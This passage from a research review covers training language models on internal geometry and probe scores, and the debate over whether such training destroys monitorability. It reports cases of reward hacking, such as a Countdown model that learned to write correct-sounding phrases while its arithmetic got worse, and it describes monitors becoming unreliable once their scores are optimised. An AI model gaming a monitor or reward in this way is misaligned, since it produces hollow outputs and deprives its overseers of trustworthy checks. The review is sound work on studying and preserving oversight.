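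The original model answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of all 1,074 questions, whose sums went up to 96. Todd and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, at layer 4 and left the rest of the model unchanged. The loss applied only to activations at layer 18, just before the model answered. It used eight probes' planes, one for each combination of a variable (the starting month or the offset) and a period (2, 5, 10 or 20). The target position for value v on a circle of period T was

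μᵥ = m + 1.45 r₀ Q (cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T)).

Here m is the centre of the original model's average positions, r₀ is their typical distance from m, and Q is the rotation or reflection that best fits the circle to them. The main term of the loss was the squared distance between each value's average position and its target, divided by r₀². A second term kept the individual activations from collapsing onto those averages.

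The loss used the numbers in each question but never the answer. Training covered 210 questions with sums up to 24. For comparison, Todd and colleagues trained another adapter on the correct answers to the same questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | All sums | 2–24 (training range) | 25–48 | 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3 | 79.0 | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| Trained on answers | 71.9 | 100.0 | 78.0 | 58.6 |
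| Trained on circles | 73.3 | 96.8 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

These are the best results from many settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8% overall, far better than the original model. Training on circles left the model's scores on general tests of knowledge and school mathematics almost unchanged.

In control experiments, accuracy depended on the choice of target. Placing the same circles in random planes reduced accuracy to 28.4%, and shuffling which value belonged at which position reduced it to 10.2%. Training the model so that linear probes output the numbers themselves gave 45.9%, and placing the values evenly along a line gave 60.5%. Enlarging the original model's arrangement in the eight planes without otherwise changing it gave 61.9%, so about 70% of the improvement was possible without making the circles more regular.

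### Patching the improved circles

Todd and colleagues replaced the original model's coordinates in the eight planes at layer 18 with those of the trained model. If the trained model's better circles caused its better answers, this should have improved the original model's answers too, but accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching a random set of directions had a similarly small effect.

Todd and colleagues then found the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. Patching these raised accuracy to 68.9%. To learn what the directions carried, they replaced each question's values there with the average over all questions that had the same sum. Accuracy was still 60.5%, compared with 22.2% when they averaged over questions with the same offset and 20.7% when they averaged over questions with the same starting month. The directions therefore mainly carried the sum,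 which was not part of the loss. Training the model to represent the two numbers more cleanly had also given it a cleaner representation of their sum, outside the planes that the loss measured.

The failed patch shows that the improved circles at layer 18 do not by themselves explain the improvement, but it does not prove that the circles were irrelevant. The adapter was at layer 4, so it could have improved the model's handling of the two numbers at every layer from there to layer 18. If the model had already added the numbers by layer 18, correcting them there would have been too late. Patching the circles at earlier layers would test this. The patch also combined new values for the two numbers with an old value for their sum, a combination that may never normally occur in the model.

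### Line breaks

Todd and colleagues repeated the experiment on text wrapped to a fixed width, where the model has to predict when each line will end. To do this, it must track how many characters the current line contains. In the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for successive counts form a curve like part of a helix. Todd and colleagues trained an adapter in layers 0 to 5 to move the activations onto an ideal helix, defined by three probes at layer 5. They trained on widths up to 150 characters and tested on widths up to 300.

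| Model | Average error in characters | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on text | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

The model trained on the helix improved at 95% of the combinations of width and number of preceding lines. After five or more lines, it was within about 0.4 characters of the model trained on text. Training on text reduced the error more but barely improved the fit to the helix, so ranking the two models by that fit would have put the one with the larger error first.

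The exact shape also mattered less than in the month task. Training a single probe to report the number of characters reduced the error to 7.9, only slightly worse than with the helix. Even an ideal helix in a random three-dimensional subspace reduced it to 10.6, almost half the improvement. Some of the benefit evidently came from training on character counts in any form.

As with the months, patching the trained model's three helix coordinates into the original model had little effect, reducing the error from 13.5 to 12.9. This time, a few other directions could not account for the improvement either. Patching the 16 directions that differed most raised the error to 16.1, and patching 1,024 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions recovered about two-thirds of the gain.

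### Parallel directions and inference

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tests a geometric objective on a task from neuroscience. On each trial, a model sees one of four nonsense words and chooses "left" or "right". A hidden context determines the correct choice for each word. From time to time the context switches without warning, which reverses the correct choice for every word. After a switch, a model that has inferred this rule can make one mistake and then get the other three words right, whereas a model that learns each word separately has to make a mistake on every one.

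Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after that initial mistake. Activations differed between the two contexts in a more consistent direction in sessions with inference than in those without. This was a correlation, so they trained models to have consistent directions and checked whether the models then showed inference.

They grouped activations by context, correct response and size of reward. Each had two values, which gave eight groups. If μ(c, r, o) is the average activation for context c, response r and reward o, then the effect of context is

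d(r, o) = μ(2, r, o) − μ(1, r, o).

There are four such differences, one for each combination of response and reward. The loss penalised low cosines between these differences, did the same for the effects of response and reward, and had no language-modelling term. Zeng and Wang compared training on this loss with ordinary fine-tuning on sequences of trials.

| Training | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first new word |
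|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 0.45 |
| Parallel directions | 43.2% | 0.63 |
| Sequences of trials | 76.1% | 0.77 |

The effect depended on which third of the layers the loss was applied to. Applying it to the lower third raised accuracy on the first new word by 0.05, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Applying it to the middle third raised accuracy by 0.17, and applying it to the upper third raised it by 0.21. The middle and upper layers had also represented context most consistently in sessions with inference.

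Zeng and Wang conclude that the geometry plays a functional role in inference. The experiment shows that the objective changed behaviour, but calculating the loss also required labels for the hidden context and correct response on every trial. The text never states the context, so a model probably has to infer something about it from earlier trials before it can make the differences parallel. The loss may therefore have taught the models to track the context, and parallel directions may be only one of several arrangements that would have worked. Training with the same labels but a different target shape would test this, as the straight-line targets did in the month task.

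### Fewer dimensions and grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, studied this in small networks trained on problems such as adding two numbers modulo 97. The effective dimension of the activations always fell before the networks generalised, so Kazanskii tried to bring the fall forward. The new loss was

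L = L_task + λ(t) Σₗ Σ_{k>d*} λₖ⁽ˡ⁾,

where λₖ⁽ˡ⁾ is the variance along principal component k of layer l. The penalty is the variance outside the first d* components. Its strength λ(t) is 0 early in training and then rises gradually.

| Task | Fully connected network | With penalty | Transformer | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 89,400 | 48,700 |
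| Permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 72,600 | 48,900 |

The numbers are average training steps before generalisation, using the best settings for each task. Runs that never generalised count as the maximum number of steps, so the true averages without the penalty could be higher. Kazanskii had no separate validation data and chose the settings using test results. That could exaggerate the modest gains for transformers, but it is unlikely to account for a 52-fold gain.

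The acceleration is real, but low dimension may not have caused it. In ordinary training on addition, the effective dimension of the deepest layer had halved after about 19,000 steps, but the networks that generalised took another 264,000 steps to do so. A fall in dimension was therefore not enough. The choice between 16 and 64 target dimensions also made little difference. With ten runs per setting, the fully connected networks took 7,000 steps on average with either limit, and 17,000 when Kazanskii allowed only two dimensions.

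The penalty can also fall without any change in effective dimension. Halving all the activations divides every variance, and so the penalty, by 4, and the readout can double its weights to compensate. The penalty may therefore have worked partly by discouraging large activations. Increasing ordinary weight decay, which discourages large weights, reduced the average to 27,200 steps without any geometric penalty, although the time varied greatly between runs. Kazanskii hypothesises that the penalty increases the loss for high-dimensional memorising solutions.

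The same penalty could also hinder generalisation in wider models. With a target of four dimensions, it halved the time to generalisation in transformers of width 32, but only two of five runs generalised within the limit at width 64, and only one at width 128. Without the penalty, all five runs generalised at both of these larger widths. Kazanskii suggests that the target needs retuning for larger models.

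### Why did some objectives work?

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest explanations but cannot establish one.

| Objective | Earlier evidence about the geometry | Weights trained | Also trained on the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low CKA | None linking it to better predictions | All | Yes |
| Circles and helix | Interventions on the model | Adapter | No |
| Parallel directions | Correlation with inference | Adapter | No |
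| Fewer dimensions | Fell before generalisation | All | Yes |

Training on a geometric target can change a model's behaviour even when only correlations had linked that geometry to behaviour. This happened with parallel directions and with fewer dimensions. In the month task, interventions had already shown that the model uses the geometry. Training that geometry worked, but training it in random planes failed, which shows that the location mattered.

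The line-break results are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Before training, Todd and colleagues removed the three principal components that contained most of the variation in average activations between character counts, and the error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5. Removing the three directions of the helix probes had little effect at widths in the training range. Yet training toward an ideal helix reduced the error to 7.3 in the probes' directions and only to 13.2 in the principal components, so knowing which directions the model needed was not enough to choose the best target. The ideal helix may have been the wrong shape for the principal components, since using the original model's own averages as targets there reduced the error to 9.6.

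Another possible explanation is that the objectives differ in how easily training can satisfy them without affecting the outputs. Two representations can differ enough to have low CKA in many ways. Yunis also trained every weight on the task at the same time, so the readout could adapt to any new arrangement, and the task loss favored changes that kept predictions accurate. In the month task, each value had a fixed destination, and every layer after layer 4 was frozen. The adapter could reach those destinations only through the model's existing processing, and the later layers could not adjust to cancel the effect.

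This explanation seems the most likely of the three because it follows from the fact that readouts can compensate for changes in geometry. It is still a conjecture, since none of the studies varied the amount of freedom while holding the target constant. A precise target is not enough either, because the random planes were just as precise. Freedom also doesn't always prevent an objective from working. Kazanskii trained every weight, and the penalty had an easy loophole, but the networks still generalised sooner. A direct test would repeat the month experiment with the later layers trainable and a loss that preserved the model's original answers. If the circles improved but the answers did not, freedom in the later layers would be a good explanation.

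A third explanation, which Yunis believes but did not test, is that language modelling uses more of a network's capacity than image classification. On this account, an image classifier with few classes has room to rearrange its features, but a language model can never predict every token correctly and has little spare capacity, so training lowers CKA in a superficial way. The month task is compatible with this explanation, because questions about months are a tiny part of what Llama does. Kazanskii's wider transformers had more capacity and did worse, but they are not clear evidence against it, because their four-dimensional target became more restrictive as width increased.

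Capacity is the easiest of the three to test. Yunis's image classifiers learned only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Training the same networks on 100 classes and then on all 1,000, with the same CKA penalty, would make the task harder without changing the architecture or the test. If Yunis is right, the gain over a random ensemble should shrink, and CKA between gradients should stay high while CKA between activations falls.

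## What happens when a probe's score becomes a reward or a loss?

Training on a circle or a helix specifies where each activation should go. Developers can also train on a probe's score, which estimates how strongly a property, such as honesty or toxicity, is present. This is attractive when outputs are hard to grade, because a probe adds very little computation, while checking every claim in a long answer takes a person or a second model with web search. But training may change the score without changing the property, and it may make the probe less accurate.

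### Rewards and losses

Suppose a model writes reply y with probability π(y), the reply produces activation h, and a probe gives it the score q(h), where a high score indicates something undesirable. The developer wants to lower the average score. Its gradient with respect to the model's weights has two terms:

∇E[q(h)] = E[q(h) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇q(h)].

Fel and colleagues use a version of this equation to separate two kinds of pressure. The first term changes how likely each reply is, and the second changes a given reply's score by changing the activations it produces.

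In reinforcement learning, a model samples replies, each reply earns a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. When the reward is a probe's score, standard methods don't pass gradients through the probe, so the score affects training only through the sampled replies. If the developer puts the score in the loss instead, gradients pass through the probe and can change the activations directly.

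For example, suppose a model gives reply A half the time and reply B half the time, and the probe scores them 2 and 0, for an average of 1, where lower is better. Reinforcement learning could lower the average to 0.8 by reducing A's share to 40%, which changes what users read. Using the score as a loss could produce the same average by lowering A's score to 1.6, while the model still writes A half the time and users see no difference.

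The separation is imperfect because the same weights produce every reply, so making B more likely can also change the activations that A produces. Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) that a monitor used as a training target can become less reliable, even when its score affects training only through the reward.

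Developers can limit the pressure by reading the score from a frozen copy of the original model. The copy computes its own activations from the new model's reply, so the score depends only on the text, and the second term is exactly 0. If developers instead read the current model's activations and block the gradient, training ignores the second term, but the activations used for the score still change with every update. Neither method ensures that a reply with a better score is a better reply.

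### Rewards for correcting hallucinations

Goodfire, an interpretability research company, used a frozen copy in reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) applied this method to hallucinations, the false claims that language models make when answering factual questions.

The researchers had the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT write long answers about subjects such as history, law and biology. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web search to label the claims as supported or not. They then trained one probe to find claims in an answer and another to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model in training chose whether to keep, retract or correct it, and wrote a short passage doing so.

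The reward used two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections. These were also trained on Gemini's labels, and they took the original Gemma's activations as input. The researchers multiplied the probe's score by scores for legibility and staying on topic, so a passage needed to score well on all three to earn a high reward.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It included the monitoring probes and chose among 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim. Of that reduction, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with, and 13 came from fixing individual claims. The other 35 came from inserting the passages into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

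Much of this reduction did not require reinforcement learning, since the original Gemma achieved roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its own inserted passages. The 10 points are the clearest measure of how training changed the model when it worked without help.

The trained model's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so style and completeness probably changed little. But Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results. If it consistently judged some false claims to be true, the probes could have learned the same error, and the final grading would not have revealed it. Prasad and colleagues checked samples of the labels by hand, which reduces this concern.

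When Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among 32 candidates, the probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, although this comparison used only one training run. The probes that flagged false claims had never supplied a reward. On the trained model, 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, and they caught 56% of all hallucinations. These figures include errors in locating the claims, so we can't tell from them how much training itself affected the probes.

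Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, an article that accompanies the paper, concludes that the model's behaviour was far easier to change than its representations, but calls the result "only a first data point". Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

### A correctness probe as the whole reward

A more accurate probe did much worse in a Stanford student project. The course report, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model had to combine three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A simple program could check every answer, so the students could compare the probe's score with correctness throughout training.

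They first trained the model with the program's verdict as the reward. A linear probe applied at the end of the model's reasoning then distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.982. Using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 finished attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the puzzles with the highest probe scores, it was right 98% of the time.

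Yeung and Ramaswamy then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward.

| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points while the probe's score approached its maximum. Accuracy and the probe's score stayed close together for the first 30 steps, so a short trial would have shown little sign of this problem.

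A second run, which started from a less accurate model, shows that the probe was rewarding stock phrasing, such as "step by step" and "therefore". The students counted seven kinds of these phrases. After ordinary training with the checking program, 15% of replies contained at least three of them, and the number of phrases correlated with correctness at 0.32. After training on the probe, every reply contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. For the problem of making 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, one reply gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

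This is causal Goodhart, because correct solutions had tended to have a certain style, and training produced the style without the correct arithmetic. The probe's AUROC measured how well it ranked replies from the earlier model, in which style and correct arithmetic usually occurred together, so it could not be used to predict how well the probe would rank replies that training had selected for their scores.

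Yeung and Ramaswamy also read the score from a copy of the model, but they updated the copy each round, whereas Prasad and colleagues kept theirs fixed. This might explain some of the difference in results. But the failure was visible in the text, so a fixed copy might have rewarded the same style. Gemma was also 24 times as large as the other model, and its reward included checks besides the probe. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time.

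The students also claim that training on the probe made its direction partly control correctness, rather than only predict it. Before this training, steering along the direction had about the same effect on accuracy as steering along random directions. Afterwards, steering along it at one strength gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than steering along a random direction. This is weak evidence, because each test used about 97 puzzles, so the difference has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and because the random direction did better at twice the strength.

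### Ranking, multiplying and baselines

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose three ways to use the probe in training, two of which they tested. All three keep the checking program as the reward or part of it.

In the first, the reward was the program's grade multiplied by the probe's score. A wrong answer got a grade of at most 0.1, so its reward could not exceed 0.1 even with a perfect probe score. A correct answer got a grade of 1, so its reward was higher than any wrong answer's if its probe score was above 0.1. The model trained this way got 61.1% of its first answers right, compared with 58.3% for a model trained the ordinary way.

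In the second, the model wrote eight replies to each puzzle, and training used only the four with the highest probe scores. The program still determined their rewards. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, and the average number of answers in a reply fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Selecting replies by probe score therefore changed the model's behavior even though the score was never part of the reward.

Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant when the students counted one reply per puzzle, but both methods avoided the collapse caused by using the probe alone. They avoided it largely because of the checking program, so they are less useful for tasks such as open-ended writing, where no such program exists and a probe would be most valuable.

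The third proposal uses the probe as a baseline, a number that training subtracts from each reward to reduce random variation in the updates. For reply i in a group of G, the adjusted reward is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ,

where rᵢ is the program's verdict and vⱼ is the probe's score for another reply. The baseline b doesn't depend on reply i, so its average contribution to the gradient is b × E[∇log π(y)]. That is 0, because E[∇log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1. On average, the probe cannot push the model in any direction, whatever it scores. The argument is sound, but the students did not run the experiment. The method can make training more stable but does not teach the model anything that the program's verdict doesn't.

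Ranking candidates by a probe's score is less drastic than training on the score, but it still relies on the score to identify good ones. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested ranking with Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. SAE features in the model were associated with the stage of a task and, in a small pilot, with success. The researchers left the model unchanged and used the features to choose among candidate sequences of movements.

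The chosen sequences had much higher feature scores than randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed only one of four tasks, the same number as with random choices or choices based on random features. The model's normal procedure succeeded all four times, and the researchers' own sampling procedure succeeded three times without reranking. These results show that the score can increase greatly without any visible benefit, even when nobody trains the model, but four episodes are too few to show that the features made the robot worse.

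### Probes as labels and in the loss

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes in two ways on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one of two replies more likely and the other less likely. The original model generated five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. Wehner and Fritz used a linear probe to select the least toxic reply in each set as the preferred one and the most toxic as the rejected one. For comparison, they repeated the selection with a text classifier.

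After training, they tested how well other probes could detect toxicity. They had fitted some of these probes before training but hadn't used them in it, and they fitted others to the trained model's activations.

| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUROC, unused earlier probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
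| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

All three methods reduced toxicity from 23%. The text classifier seems to have done slightly better, but the same classifier graded the final replies, which gave it an advantage. The difference between 11% and 14% is also only three replies out of 100.

Surprisingly, toxicity remained easier to detect after training on the probes' preferences. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to distinguish preferred from rejected replies makes a model more likely to keep the features the probe uses. A simpler explanation for why the probes kept working is that they scored the replies before training began, so later changes in the activations could not affect any label. This doesn't explain why detection got worse with the text classifier. Each condition had only one training run, so the difference between conditions may partly be noise.

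For the second method, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the probe and to 35% with it. The probe in the loss had an AUROC of 0.94. The same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.97 after ordinary training, as did a newly trained probe. Adding the probe to the loss had little effect on either behaviour or detection, so we can't infer much from this experiment about stronger pressure.

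Libon and colleagues applied more pressure. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), they used probes as the only signal for reducing harmful replies. They trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. The loss for each token was

max(0, 1 + q(h)),

which is 0 once the score q(h) reaches −1. A second term discouraged changes to the model's answers to ordinary requests.

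When Libon and colleagues included a frozen probe in the loss, the probe's part of the loss fell to 0, but the models' replies stayed above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially, and the models kept most of their general abilities. Their frozen probe had fixed weights but read the changing model, whereas in RLFR, Prasad and colleagues also froze the model that the probe read.

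Less harmful replies were not always better. The models almost never refused outright, and many replies to harmful requests were broken text, especially from Mistral. Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The probe penalised harmful content but did not specify what a good reply would be.

A similar experiment on honesty gave more useful replies. One test measured whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several. The test had only 100 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 0.05. The researchers also used this test to choose which stage of training to report. The improvement over 0.47 is probably real, but the ranking of the probes is less certain.

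New linear probes could still detect both properties, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the original models' values. The main test used existing examples of harmful and harmless text, so it shows that the trained models still distinguished such text when processing it. It did not test whether a probe would recognise the same property in everything the models wrote.

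Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, later returned to the harmfulness experiment and used reinforcement learning with a frozen copy of the original model. At the same level of general ability, this reduced harmfulness more than the updated probes had, and it left harmfulness easier to detect. The result supports separating the score from the activations during training, but the new experiment also changed the methods for training the model and finding the direction.

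They also propose penalising how much a model relies on a property. If the readout is s = a · h and the property has direction v, a simple measure of reliance is a · v, the rate at which the output changes along v. Penalising (a · v)² discourages the readout from using the property without requiring the model to stop representing it. Fel and colleagues used a penalty of this general kind while training models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on data that encouraged them to flatter users. The penalty reduced flattery and preserved general abilities, and a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the property.

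### The dispute over training on internals

Critics call training on a model's internals the "most forbidden technique", mainly because they worry that developers will lose an independent measurement. Developers who train only on outputs can still examine the activations for signs that good outputs have a bad cause. If they train on the activations too, a reassuring probe score may merely reflect that training. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum post, applies this criticism to Goodfire. It argues that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it, but leaves open whether Goodfire's approach avoids the problem.

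Supporters of this research reply that every training signal is a proxy. Human ratings, unit tests and text classifiers are all imperfect measures of what developers want, and models can learn to satisfy them in unintended ways. Supporters therefore argue that training on internals should be judged on its own evidence, and that a general ban would rule out signals that might work better than output grades. They add that interpretability covers many methods, so training that makes one probe unreliable may leave other methods reliable.

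The reply is right that being a proxy does not disqualify a signal. But it doesn't answer the worry about independence, because developers who train on every available proxy have nothing left to check the result with. Critics also argue that companies will adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it does damage, when the companies should have to show first that it doesn't.

Goodfire argues that interpretability should shape what a model learns without working against gradient descent. If the desired behaviour is the easiest way to improve the score, the probe does not have to be robust to every other way of improving it. Both main results fit this argument. For Gemma, writing better corrections seems to have been an easy way to earn the reward, while for the small Countdown model, copying the style of a correct solution was easier than doing the arithmetic. Nobody can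 reliably predict before training whether the desired behaviour or a shortcut will be easier.

Researchers also disagree about repeatedly updating the probe during training. One concern is that this pushes the model to make the property undetectable by any probe of that kind, whereas after training on a fixed probe, a new one may still find it. Libon and colleagues' results are evidence against this for short training, since new probes still worked after 50 steps. But when they replaced the probe with a new one after each step, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers. Much longer training could have a larger effect.

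The two sides disagree less about using these techniques now than about researching them. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with two Goodfire staff members, the company accepts that its techniques are immature and probably should not yet be used on the most advanced models.

### What must stay outside training

After training on a probe, developers need to know whether the behaviour improved and whether they can still detect the property. They cannot determine either from the probe they trained on. In one of Fel and colleagues' experiments, letting gradients pass through a probe's score made the probe much less accurate, but training still suppressed cheating on the task. In Libon and colleagues' experiment with a frozen probe, the probe also became unreliable, but the harmful replies continued. These two outcomes could be distinguished only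 by testing the outputs.

Output tests are not enough either, because they cannot show whether a monitor will work after release. Developers need a probe that played no part in training to check that. In both experiments, newly fitted probes could still detect the property, so developers could have replaced the unreliable monitor with one of them.

A held-out probe should also have different sources of error. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on separate sets of 500 replies, and the average cosine between the probes' weight vectors was only 0.25. But all ten were trained on labels from the same text classifier, so the classifier's errors could have affected them all. Wehner and Fritz also used this classifier to measure the final toxicity rate, so human labels on some of the replies would have provided a more independent check.

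A test is not independent if developers use it to choose among models, even if they keep it out of the loss and the reward. Libon and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their harmfulness models with one set of prompts and then testing them on another. If a team changes its training method each time a model fails the final test and stops when one passes, the test has become part of the selection process, and the team needs a new test.
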